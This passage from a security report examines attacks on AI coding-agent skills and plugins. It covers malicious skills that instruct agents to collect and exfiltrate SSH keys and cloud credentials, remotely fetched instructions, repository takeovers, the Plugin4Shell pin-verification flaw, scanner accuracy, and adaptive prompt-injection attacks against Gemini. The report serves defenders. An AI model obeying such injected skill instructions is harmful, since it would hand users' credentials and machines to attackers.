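| 10. Cross-platform reuse | Security settings get lost when a skill moves to another agent |

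The list covers malicious skills, vulnerable skills and the conditions that make both more dangerous. It has no entry for harmful skills, where the user is the attacker. That is reasonable for a list meant to protect users, but a company that works through all ten items still won't know whether its staff can use a skill to attack someone else.

According to Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained*, the order roughly follows a skill's path from author to user and is not a ranking, and OWASP is withholding severity scores until a separate scoring system is ready. Ankerholz nevertheless gives each entry a severity level, and these match the levels in OWASP's June draft. The draft contains at least one error. It cites Snyk for the claim that all malicious skills combined harmful code with harmful instructions, but Snyk's figure was 91%.

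Adversa AI, a security company that reviewed the list, argues for restricting access first rather than starting with malicious skills. It catalogued nine public incidents involving coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, and none involved a malicious skill. Instead, legitimate tools had too much access and too few limits. Nine incidents are a small sample, and Li and colleagues describe a malicious-skill campaign in July 2026 that did steal developers' credentials. Still, Adversa AI's advice is sensible because restricting access limits the damage from mistakes as well as attacks.

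### Skills compared with software packages

Developers have long installed strangers' code from npm and PyPI, the main Python package registry. If skills are another kind of package, the defences developed for those registries should also work for skills.

Guo and colleagues found the same reverse shell in a malicious PyPI package and a calculator skill, with only the attacker's address changed. Koi had previously seen attackers use misspelled names and appealing disguises on npm and in browser extension stores. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare skill registries to npm and PyPI in their early years, when growth also far outpaced security.

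Some of the claimed differences are also weaker than they sound. Liu and colleagues stress that skills run with the user's privileges from the start, so an attacker doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, but the malicious Nx packages on npm also ran with their users' privileges. People can hash, sign and compare versions of a text file as well as they can with code, though Adversa AI treats this as a difference between code and skills. It is difficult to judge what a changed sentence will make an agent do.

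Skills differ from packages in that their written instructions take effect only through the agent, whereas a library's code doesn't need a language model to interpret it. Guo and colleagues find no direct equivalent to this in package registries. Unit 42 adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. Adversa AI notes that a skill approved for one model may be dangerous with a weaker one, even if the skill hasn't changed.

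Skills can therefore cause harm in ways that packages can't, but most attackers so far have used familiar tricks. Skill registries can adopt many of the controls that package registries use, such as verifying publishers, signing releases and pinning versions, because these work for prose as well as code. These controls would have made ClawHavoc harder to run, but they wouldn't have stopped a verified publisher from releasing money-radar, whose attack depended on an instruction to use the links provided.

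## Skills and plugins that change after review

The publisher of money-radar could change its list of products at any time without touching the skill. A review covers particular files on a particular day, and the agent may run something different later. This can happen in four ways:

- The skill fetches instructions from the internet when someone uses it.
- The publisher releases a changed version.
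- Someone else takes over the repository behind a marketplace listing.
- The agent's installer doesn't check that it received the version it asked for.

An outdated review can be worse than none, because a company may give a skill more access once somebody has approved it.

### Instructions fetched when the skill runs

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, much like Reddit. In February 2026, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that its skill included a routine that agents ran every few hours without supervision. The agent checked its version of the skill against the one on Moltbook's website and, if the site's was newer, replaced its instructions with the new ones. The downloads included the routine itself, so Moltbook could also change how later updates worked.

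Moltbook's routine saved whatever the website returned, so Moltbook's operator could have sent malicious instructions to all 1.5 million users, and presumably so could anyone who broke into the website. Browsers also update themselves, which is usually good for security, but unlike Moltbook's routine, a browser normally checks that an update carries its maker's signature.

In the same study, about 2.9% of the ClawHub skills (a little over 100) relied on outside content that could control the agent. Among the 76 confirmed malicious skills, 21% (about 16) did. Attackers evidently favor this design, but most publishers who use it probably mean no harm, so a registry can't treat it as proof of malice.

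The security company AIR demonstrated the risk in June 2026 with a skill of its own that passed review but depended on outside content AIR could change afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that the demonstration was harmless by design and collected only users' email addresses.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. This figure is AIR's own, and the company sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons. In *Plugin4Shell*, published that September, AIR writes that it "seized control" of these agents. Collecting an email address is much less serious than controlling a machine, although an attacker in the same position could have tried to do much more.

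### A new version from the publisher

A publisher can also release a harmless skill, wait for people to install it and then make it harmful. In August 2026, Zenity Labs reported such a campaign on skills.sh, in which attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, the copies did nothing malicious until they had a good number of downloads. The attackers then added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials, publishing tokens and database passwords, and send them out.

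One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though this isn't a count of people, and some installs may date from before the change. Zenity Labs couldn't say how many people lost credentials. It also found hundreds of reserved package names with nothing in them, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong. It believes the attackers were keeping these names for later.

Whether a change made after review reaches existing users depends on how they update. Red Hat (2026) explains that reinstalling a Claude Code plugin with no fixed version fetches the current contents of the repository's default branch, its main line of development. A malicious change on that branch reaches everyone who installs the plugin while it remains there, including people whose colleagues reviewed the plugin a week earlier.

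### A repository that someone else can take over

In the Zenity case, the same attackers controlled the skills throughout, but a skill can also pass from an honest author to a stranger. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an outsider could have taken over. The directories skills.sh and SkillsDirectory listed 121 skills from these repositories.

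The skills.sh directory doesn't keep its own copies of skills, and its installer downloads each one from GitHub. If an author renames their GitHub account, the old name may become available, and whoever registers it may be able to create a repository at the old address. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories with enough downloads, but many skills are too new or obscure to qualify. After a takeover, the listing looks the same, but people who install the skill get the new owner's files.

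Most of the 121 skills were not popular. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The full number of vulnerable skills is probably higher than 121, because the researchers had to register GitHub accounts by hand to test for the weakness and so checked only repositories with at least five stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks). They kept the account names they had registered so that nobody else could use them, and told the directories about the problem.

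While collecting skills, Holzbauer and colleagues found 21,800 that a directory still listed but that were no longer in the linked repository. Most of these are presumably harmless leftovers from skill authors reorganising their projects, but the broken listings show that the directories weren't keeping track of what their links pointed to.

AIR has described a larger case, which it calls SkillJacking, involving 925 skills and 134,000 agents. Its summary in *Plugin4Shell* says that the skills "were hijacked" through takeovers of the repositories behind them. It doesn't say whether the hijackers were criminals or AIR's own researchers, and the figures are much more alarming if they were criminals.

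### Plugin4Shell

The usual protection against all these changes to a skill's files is pinning, which means fixing an add-on to one reviewed version. A hash, a short string computed from the contents of the files, identifies the version, and changing a single character in the files produces a different hash. A marketplace can list a plugin with the hash of the version its reviewers approved, and the agent should then install only that version.

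In September 2026, AIR reported that four coding agents requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that the files they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

The attacker needed control of the repository, so the flaw was most dangerous when the author was dishonest, an account had been stolen or the repository had changed hands. Pinning is supposed to protect users in exactly those situations. The attack could succeed even if the marketplace was trustworthy and its review was thorough. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) explains that with automatic updates turned on, the user didn't have to click anything.

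AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares AIR's account of their responses with the vendors' own pages, which it checked on 27 September:

| Agent | Vendor's response | State on 27 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix on 17 June | Fixed from version 2.1.179, though the release notes don't mention it |
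| Codex | OpenAI released a fix, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed from version 0.146.0, and listed among the changes |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No sign of a fix in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | Google said on 4 August that it would not fix a tool it was retiring | Still vulnerable |

Google had already moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to another tool in June. That is a reasonable way to retire a product, but it leaves the remaining users with a known flaw that Google won't repair. GitHub's position on Copilot is harder to defend, because GitHub promised in its documentation that changes to a repository could not affect a pinned plugin, and its owner, Microsoft, had had more than three months to make that true.

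*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that compares the downloaded files with the pin and stops if they differ. Only the agent's maker can add this check. AIR explains that a marketplace could reduce the risk by restricting where publishers host their plugins, but this would exclude hosts the agents officially support and wouldn't help users of Gemini CLI.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is doubtful because Holzbauer and colleagues had already described the abandoned repositories. The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline had the flaw, but were not necessarily attacked. The finding is still serious. Two of the vendors changed their products in response, and the flaw exposed even people who had followed the standard advice.

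Digital Matters found no CVE entry for the flaw and no advisory from any of the four vendors. Claude Code's release notes listed nine items, on topics such as scrolling and dropped connections, but none about pins.

### Self-contained packages

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise skill authors to put everything a skill needs in its own folder and leave updates to the marketplace. The reviewer can then read all the instructions the author intends the agent to follow. A self-contained version of Moltbook's skill would have changed only when the marketplace released a new version, and AIR's demonstration would not have worked.

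Some skills can't be fully self-contained. One that reports share prices has to fetch them, and one that helps with a fast-changing cloud service may need the current documentation. Skill authors can reduce the risk by keeping the instructions in the folder and fetching only data, but prompt injection is still possible because whoever controls the documentation page can put instructions in it.

The code on a developer's machine can also change while the reviewed folder stays the same if a script installs the latest version of a software library each time it runs. Red Hat describes a skill that invokes a command, which calls a script, which reaches an MCP server. The user agreed to the installation, but not to each of those steps. A package is self-contained only if its author has also fixed the versions of everything it calls.

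### Pinning with verification

Pinning works well against changed versions and repositories with new owners, as long as the installer checks the hash. A developer who had pinned one of the Zenity skills while it was harmless would have kept the harmless copy. A stranger who took over an abandoned repository couldn't practically produce different files with the approved hash, so an attempt to install the changed files would fail.

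Holzbauer and colleagues go further and recommend that directories store a permanent copy of each version. ClawHub already distributes skills from its own servers, so a takeover of an author's old GitHub address doesn't affect what its users download. A stored copy also remains available if the author deletes the repository. However, storing copies makes a directory a more attractive target, and the directory has to withdraw versions that turn out to be dangerous.

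A pin covers only the files that went into the hash. It would have made no difference to AIR's demonstration, because the content that could change was outside the package. If the reviewer missed something malicious in the first version, every later installation from that pin will also include it.

The main drawback of pinning is that it delays security fixes. When an author fixes a flaw, users who have pinned a version keep the flawed one until someone reviews the new one. The Plugin4Shell fix was in the agents themselves, so a company that allowed its staff to run only a reviewed version of Claude Code stayed exposed until it approved version 2.1.179 or later. Nothing in the release notes indicated to reviewers that the update was urgent.

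Pinning is probably still the better default for skills, since the publisher of an unpinned skill can change what the agent does without asking anyone. But a company that pins versions needs someone to watch for updates. Otherwise, it reduces the risk of a malicious change but gradually becomes more exposed to well-known flaws in old versions.

### What a signature adds

A hash shows whether two sets of files are identical. A signature also shows that the holder of a particular key authorised the release. *Signed Plugin Updates in WordPress*, by the plugin maker WPManageNinja, describes how to combine them. The publisher signs a record containing the new version's hash. Before unpacking the download, the user's software checks the record's signature and then checks that the download matches the hash.

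An installer that remembered an author's key would help with abandoned repositories. Someone who registers the author's old account name gets the address but not the key, so the installer could reject their files. It could also let honest publishers release updates without every user having to change a pin by hand.

A signature shows who published a skill, but not whether the skill is safe. The attackers in the Zenity case could have signed their copies with their own keys. Those signatures would have been valid, and only users who knew which publisher to expect could have used them to spot the copies. A verified publisher can also turn dishonest or make a mistake.

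An honest publisher can lose control of its releases, so knowing and trusting the publisher does not protect users from a malicious version. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) summarises a September case in which attackers compromised a legitimate MemTensor plugin that gives OpenClaw a longer memory. Three versions on npm contained a program that stole cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials. The attackers had reportedly obtained MemTensor's publishing tokens through its release pipeline.

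Signing might have prevented this if MemTensor had kept the key somewhere the pipeline couldn't reach. But many maintainers want the pipeline to sign releases automatically, which lets an attacker who controls the pipeline produce a genuine signature for a malicious version. Signatures also don't help if the installer doesn't check for them. npm installed the malicious Nx packages even though they lacked their usual signed record.

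### Reviewing every change

Even with pinning and signatures, someone must decide whether a new version is acceptable. The safest policy is to treat each update as a new skill and hold it back until a reviewer has compared it with the previous version. Reviewing only the differences saves time, but the reviewer may not notice what a small edit changes elsewhere. For example, one added sentence in a SKILL.md file can send the agent to a different website.

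A company with 50 skills that each change twice a month has 100 updates to review every month. If reviewers fall behind, they may start approving updates without reading them, or staff may install skills without asking. Digital Matters recommends limiting who can add new plugin sources and keeping a record of the repositories that existing pins refer to. This at least limits how much there is to review.

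Registries can automate part of the repeat review by rescanning skills, as ClawHub does daily. A rescan should detect harmful instructions added to the skill's own files, but not those on a website that the skill consults, unless the scanner follows the link. Even then, it checks only what the website returns at that moment. If a skill loads instructions remotely, the reviewer has to decide whether to trust the website's owner with future changes as well.

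Reviewers can't always undo a malicious update after they find it. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs had identified, but TechRadar notes that copies remained on the machines of people who had already installed them. Those users had to find and delete the copies themselves, and a pin would have kept the malicious version in place for anyone who had approved it. A registry therefore needs a way to warn existing users, but skills.sh records a download only if the user's installer has usage reporting turned on.

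## How common dangerous skills are and what scanners can tell

Published estimates of how many skills are dangerous range from 0.16% to 46.8%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted only confirmed malicious skills and found 157 among 98,380, or 0.16%. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted security weaknesses of any kind and found them in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues reported the 46.8% figure, which is the share of ClawHub's skills that the registry's own scanners had flagged by March 2026.

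The antivirus company ESET analysed the largest sample, about 900,000 skills, for its report on the first half of 2026. It judged around 25,000 of them suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

| Study | Date (2026) | Sample | Method | What the study counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
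| Liu and colleagues | January | 31,132 skills from two directories | Rules, then a language model | Malicious, careless or risky features | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (Snyk) | February | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub | Rules and language models, with human confirmation of malicious cases | Any issue; a critical issue; confirmed malicious | 36.82%; 13.4%; 76 skills (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues | February | 98,380 skills from the same two directories | Rules and a language model, then a test run, then two reviewers | Confirmed malicious | 157 skills (0.16%) |
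| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | Skills on three marketplaces | The marketplaces' own scanners | Flagged | 6.0% to 46.8% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | March | 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and its repository | A language model reads the surrounding project | Still suspicious | 15 pairs (0.52%) |
| Koc and colleagues | May | 67,453 skills from ClawHub | Three scanners, then a language model's verdict | Suspicious; malicious | 25,504 (37.8%); 206 (0.3%) |
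| Expert Insights (ESET) | July | About 900,000 skills | ESET's analysis | Suspicious; malicious | About 25,000 (2.8%); over 3,000 (0.3%) |

The rates above 20% all count alarms or risky features, while those below 2% mostly count skills that a person or program judged malicious. The 0.52% rate is a special case because two scanners had already flagged every skill in that sample.

### What the studies counted

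In their January study, Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm, because their detector can't reliably distinguish them. One of the mildest items on their list is failing to specify exact versions of the software libraries a skill uses, which many honest authors do. Their 26.1% therefore covers malicious skills, vulnerable skills and some with only minor lapses.

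They also found severe patterns, which they say strongly suggest malicious intent, in 5.2% of skills. The February study, by an overlapping team, tested suspicious skills from the same two directories and confirmed only 0.16% as malicious, about one-thirtieth of that share. Harmless and malicious skills can contain the same code, such as a line that reads a password from an environment variable, whether to log in to a service for the user or to steal the password.

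Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.16% rate is a minimum. They ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds, and later checked 413 of the 4,130 they had not confirmed as malicious. About 1.9% of those 413 were attacks that needed several sessions to appear. If the rest were similar, the researchers missed roughly 78 attacks, and the true rate would be about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the 413 contained triggers that the short test hadn't set off. If the same share of all 4,130 were malicious, the rate would be about 4%. That is surely too high, since ordinary programs also contain code that runs only under certain conditions, but the true rate could still be well above 0.16%.

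A single attacker can also raise these rates. One was responsible for 85 of the 157 confirmed skills, using the same template to imitate a different brand in each of the 85. Without that attacker, the rate would have been less than half as high.

Snyk's 76 confirmed cases are a minimum too, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. In the same week, Koi found malicious skills that made up 12% of ClawHub, compared with Snyk's 1.9%. The two companies examined much the same registry, so most of the difference probably comes from how many skills they managed to check.

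By the end of May, ClawHub's own system rated only 0.3% of its skills as malicious. By then the registry had started blocking malicious skills and had grown more than twentyfold since Koi's count, and both changes would lower the rate. But Koi's researcher had validated each finding, while ClawHub's verdicts came from a language model, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how much safer the registry became.

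Some studies leave out skills that have disappeared. Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills, 17% of those they collected, because the repositories no longer existed. They point out that malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear, so their sample may make the directories look safer than they were a few weeks earlier.

Other reports give a count without a sample size. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a total from the security company Acronis. This is evidence of a serious problem, but 575 malicious skills would be a large share of a registry with 3,000 skills and a small share of one with 70,000. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets, but the registries were growing so quickly that the share could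 have fallen even as the number rose.

VirusTotal analysed 35,878 submitted skills for the third part of its series *From Automation to Infection*, according to its *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026). Even in a sample this large, the share of malicious skills could be quite different from the share in a registry, because people often submit files to VirusTotal when they already suspect them.

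### How headlines mislead

Snyk (2026) announced its study in a blog post with "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads" in the title. The post's table shows prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The 36% is the share of skills with any security issue, including skills that just read public web pages, and 1,467 is the number of skills in that group. Snyk had confirmed 76 malicious payloads. The title therefore overstates prompt injection by a factor of about 14 and malicious payloads by about 19.

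The blog also reports hardcoded secrets, such as passwords left in the text, in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, but the technical report by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues gives 0.7%. Both give 10.9% as the rate of suspicious downloads, so the blog's figure for secrets may be a copying error.

The average skill installation was probably much safer than the opening paragraph of Snyk's report suggests. It says that anyone who installed a skill in the past month faces a 13% chance that it has a critical flaw, which would be true only if people picked skills at random. They mostly install popular ones, and Snyk found no critical issues in the 100 most used skills on skills.sh, although attackers can fake popularity.

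Counting repositories instead of skills can also inflate the rate of flagged results. Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner flagged 19% of the skills on skills.sh, but 46% of repositories contained a flagged skill, as did 61% of repositories with widely installed skills. The repository figures are higher largely because a repository with several skills has more chances of containing a flagged one. If each skill independently had a 19% chance of being flagged, a repository with three skills would have a 47% chance of containing at least one flagged skill. The researchers warn against reading the repository figures as a measure of danger.

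### How scanners work

Skill scanners use three main methods, often in combination.

The first method is to compare a skill's files with known malware and check its links against lists of dangerous websites. VirusTotal collects the results of about 70 antivirus engines and similar services. This check can miss malicious instructions written in prose, which is a serious gap because Liu and colleagues found that 84% of the dangerous features in the malicious skills they confirmed were in SKILL.md files and less than 9% were in executable code.

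A scanner can also use fixed rules to search for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads credentials or runs something it has just downloaded. Rules take little compute and produce the same result every time, but they flag these patterns regardless of what the skill is for. In the January study, Liu and colleagues tested their scanner on 200 hand-labelled skills. The rules alone caught 91% of the vulnerable skills, but 29% of their alarms were false.

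The third method is to have a language model read the skill and judge whether its behaviour fits its stated purpose. Adding a model to the rules cut the share of false alarms to 13%, though the scanner then caught only 83% of the vulnerable skills. A model is also less consistent than fixed rules. When the team ran the model three times, it gave the same verdict each time for 94.5% of the skills, and rewording the prompt reduced agreement to 91%. This inconsistency is partly why the team gives a range of 23% to 30% alongside its headline figure of 26.1%.

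ClawHub runs three scanners on its skills. Two are VirusTotal and a set of fixed rules, and the third is NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, which combines rules with a language model. Koc and colleagues compared what the three scanners look for and how often they raised an alarm:

| Scanner | Looks for | Tends to miss | ClawHub skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Known malware and websites with bad reputations | Excessive access and undisclosed behaviour | 5,225 (7.7%) |
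| Fixed rules | Dangerous commands, exposed passwords and suspicious download sources | Whether the behaviour suits the skill's purpose | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Excessive access, risky use of tools and undisclosed behaviour | Known malware and what happens at run time | 32,856 (48.7%) |

The language model that gives the final verdict, GPT-5.5 in nearly all cases, also uses information about the skill's publisher. It rates each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. A "suspicious" rating means somebody should review the skill before trusting it.

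### Why scanners disagree

At least one of ClawHub's three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 skills were flagged by all three. Koc and colleagues also measured how well each pair of scanners agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. No pair scored above 0.082.

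Scanners also disagreed about skills on skills.sh. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five tools, including their own GPT-5.3-based check, on 27,111 skills. At least one tool flagged 8,402 skills, but 72% of those were flagged by only one tool, and 33 were flagged by all five. Each tool had also scanned a larger set of skills from the site. On these sets, one commercial scanner flagged 3.8% and the GPT-based check flagged 27.3%, so the marketplace's choice of scanner could change the share of skills that look dangerous about sevenfold.

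Much of this disagreement arises because the scanners check for different things. One ClawHub skill copies the user's meeting notes to local files, using the login of an app the user already has. SkillSpector gave it the highest risk score, 100, while ClawHub rated it clean. Both results are reasonable because the skill handles sensitive data but openly describes what it does with it. SkillSpector flagged almost a third of the skills that ClawHub rated clean.

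SkillSpector flagged only 6.8% of the 206 skills rated malicious because it had no result for 192 of them. It flagged all 14 of the others, so the 6.8% is very weak evidence of how well it detects malicious skills. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206. Koc and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the two scanners specialise in different threats, which may well be true, but the missing results make the two rates hard to compare.

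The 206 are also not all malicious in the sense of harming the person who installs them. One is a browser tool that is advertised as able to get past CAPTCHAs and other bot defences. Koc and colleagues compare it to a hacking tool, which makes it closer to a harmful skill than a malicious one. For another 50, no scanner had raised an alarm, and the language model relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin.

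Even the same scanner can flag very different shares of skills over time. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues reported that VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills it had scanned. By the end of May, the figure was 8%. The number of flagged skills had risen only from 4,421 to 5,225, while the registry had roughly quadrupled. New skills may have been safer, or the two studies may have used different VirusTotal results, since the company offers both antivirus scans and a language model's assessment. Anyone comparing rates over time needs to know whether the skills or the type of result changed.

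### Why most alarms are false

A scanner can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of the skills it flags. Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 0.3% are malicious. That is about the rate in both ClawHub's verdicts and ESET's count. Suppose also that a scanner detects 90% of malicious skills and raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones:

1. The registry has 30 malicious skills and 9,970 harmless ones.
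2. The scanner flags 27 of the malicious skills and misses 3.
3. It also flags 5% of the harmless skills, which is about 499.
4. Of its 526 alarms, 27 are correct, or about 5%.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When malicious skills are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would add only 3 correct alarms in this example. To make half the alarms correct, the registry would have to cut false alarms from 5% of harmless skills to about 0.27%.

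The same scanner's alarms would have been correct much more often on ClawHub in February, about 71% of the time, because 12% of skills there were malicious by Koi's count. On a test set that was half malicious, the figure would be 95%. The precision a company advertises for its scanner, meaning the share of alarms that are correct, therefore depends on the share of malicious skills in the test. Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their own method, but they measured it on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. Their count of 157 doesn't depend on that figure, because two people checked every case.

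Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular ones. Both results are weaker evidence than they seem. The team found the malicious skills by reviewing what the scanner had flagged, so any it had missed were unlikely to be in the test. A scanner with a 3% false alarm rate would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 skills, but would raise about 300 in a registry of 10,000. Popular skills are also likely to be tidier than the rest, so they may trigger fewer false alarms.

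A small company's experience shows the practical effect of a high false alarm rate. *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) describes running SkillSpector on six skills the company had written and 47 that came with its tools. The scanner recommended against installing 15 of them, almost all official plugins, including one for creating new skills. Churchill ran only the fixed rules, without the language model that might have dismissed some of the alarms. But he reasonably concludes that the company would have lost much of its standard toolkit if it had let the scanner block installations automatically.

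In the January study, people spent 15 to 30 minutes labelling each skill. At that speed, one person working full-time would need between three and seven weeks to check the 526 alarms in the example, and at least three years to check the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated suspicious.

One way to reduce the work is to review only skills that two scanners flag. If the scanners had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, both would flag about 24 malicious skills and 25 harmless ones. Reviewers would see far fewer false alarms but miss 6 malicious skills instead of 3. This depends on both scanners detecting the same attacks. On ClawHub, the fixed rules flagged only 26 of the 206 skills rated malicious, so requiring an alarm from both the rules and VirusTotal would have missed at least 180 of them.

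A clean result is more informative than an alarm in one respect. In the example, the scanner passes about 9,475 skills, of which 3 are malicious. A developer who installs only skills that pass therefore reduces the risk of getting a malicious one from about 1 in 330 to about 1 in 3,200, which is well worth having from an automatic check that takes little effort. The reduction depends on the assumed 90% detection rate, which an attacker can probably lower by testing a skill against the scanner before publishing it.

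### Checking a skill against its project

Most scanners examine a skill alone, although a reviewer who sees one read cloud credentials would want to know whether it belongs to a well-documented cloud project. Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether looking at the rest of the repository would help. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-based check had rated as serious risks, then had a language model compare each skill with the surrounding code and documentation. Only 15 of the 2,887 skill-repository pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

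The 0.52% figure comes from a sample of only those skills that had already set off two scanners, so it is not an estimate of how many skills overall are malicious. The sample also included no skills from ClawHub, where most of the known campaigns took place, because those skills have no GitHub repository to compare them with.

The study gives good reason to think most of these alarms were false, but 0.52% may be too low even for the skills it covered. The model read only short extracts from the documentation and at most three other files in each repository. A skill and its repository counted as suspicious only if the skill matched the project and the project looked suspicious. This rule could miss a malicious skill in an otherwise harmless repository, and the researchers concede that a skilled attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

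In their manual check, two reviewers looked at only 18 repositories and judged all of them harmless. If 15% of the repositories had been malicious, a random sample of 18 would still have had about a 1 in 20 chance of containing none.

Adding context is cheap, though. The comparison cost about a cent per skill, or a fifth of a cent when the researchers reused parts of the prompt. A marketplace could afford to run it on every flagged skill and send the remaining cases to human reviewers. Letting the model clear skills by itself would be risky, since an attacker can write the documentation that the model reads.

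### Who supplies the numbers

Nobody has a large, reliable list of which skills are malicious. Koc and colleagues call their labels a silver standard, meaning a machine produced them and no person has checked them. They say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are, and they plan to have people label some of the disputed cases. They also warn that SkillSpector and the final verdict both depend on language models, which may make the same mistakes. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

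Most of the figures also come from organizations with something to gain. Snyk's blog post advertises several of its products, and ESET sells security software, so frightening numbers help both companies' sales. The study of ClawHub has the opposite problem. Its authors work for OpenClaw's foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, so they have an interest in arguing that a suspicious skill is usually not malicious and that registries need several scanners. The evidence supports both claims.

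These interests are a reason to check how a study reached its number. Snyk's technical report makes that possible by separating confirmed cases from alarms and explaining why its count is incomplete. The exaggeration was mainly in the blog post.

### What scanners can't see

Scanning a skill's files isn't enough to fully predict what an agent will do with them. ESET describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that downloaded further scripts, which installed a cryptocurrency miner and stole SSH keys. It notes that a skill can look harmless at first and the malicious part may appear two, three or more stages later. The content a skill fetches may also change after the scan.

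Running a skill in a sandbox and watching what it does should give better evidence. Koc and colleagues consider this the most accurate approach, but say its expense makes it hard to use on a whole registry. The February study's 60-second runs also missed attacks that needed several sessions. A longer test would catch more of them, but no test can try every request a user might make. A scanner that examines one skill at a time will also miss harm that comes from combining skills that each look harmless.

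Scanners also miss skills that are plainly malicious, such as the five that Unit 42 found on ClawHub. In late 2026, Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* described a campaign, running since July, in which attackers copied popular Claude Code skills and used the copies to install a program that steals passwords. One copy had passed three security scans, and skills.sh still listed it.

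## How often models obey injected instructions

If a malicious skill gets past the scanners, or a hostile issue gets past a filter, the outcome depends on whether the model obeys the injected instructions. Developers have trained newer models to resist such instructions, and attacks succeed less often against them than against the models of 2025. How much safer this makes a coding agent depends on how many times an attacker can try and on whether the hostile text is in a bug report or in a skill, which the agent is supposed to obey.

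### How developers train resistance

One method is to teach a model to rank instructions by their source. In this instruction hierarchy, the vendor's rules outrank the user's request, which outranks anything a tool returns. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranking one. A web page can then supply facts for a task but shouldn't be able to replace it.

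When a coding agent handles issue 412, the model still has to judge whether each instruction serves the user's request. Ranking the sources isn't enough, because the useful steps for reproducing the bug also come from the lowest-ranking source.

Developers also train models on attacks, which Google DeepMind (2025) calls "model hardening". The company used an automated attacker to write injections that tried to extract sensitive information in realistic scenarios, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's original request. This lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks. But the model learns mainly from the kinds of attack the automated attacker finds, so a new kind may still work.

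An input classifier is a separate model that checks incoming text for injections, ideally before the agent acts on it. Google combines classifiers in Gemini with other protections, such as removing suspicious links and asking the user to confirm some actions. As with skill scanners, most of a classifier's alarms can be false because nearly all the text it checks is harmless. Bug reports and build guides are also full of legitimate instructions, which makes injections harder to detect.

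### Attackers that adapt

An attack success rate means little unless the attacks were strong. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes this point and describes automated attackers that revise their text based on the target's responses. Google then tests the finished injections on many different conversations, because a real attacker usually can't see what else is in the victim's prompt.

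In Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini, published in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), simple defences worked well against basic attacks but less well against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief UK. SecurityWeek describes one adaptive method that generates candidate injections, tests them on the target, drops the failures and develops the promising ones, without any knowledge of how the model works inside. In an email scenario, this method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had extra training.

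Training cut the rate almost in half, but a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time. Although those models are now old, adaptive attackers have also beaten many other published defences.

### What developers report about their 2026 models

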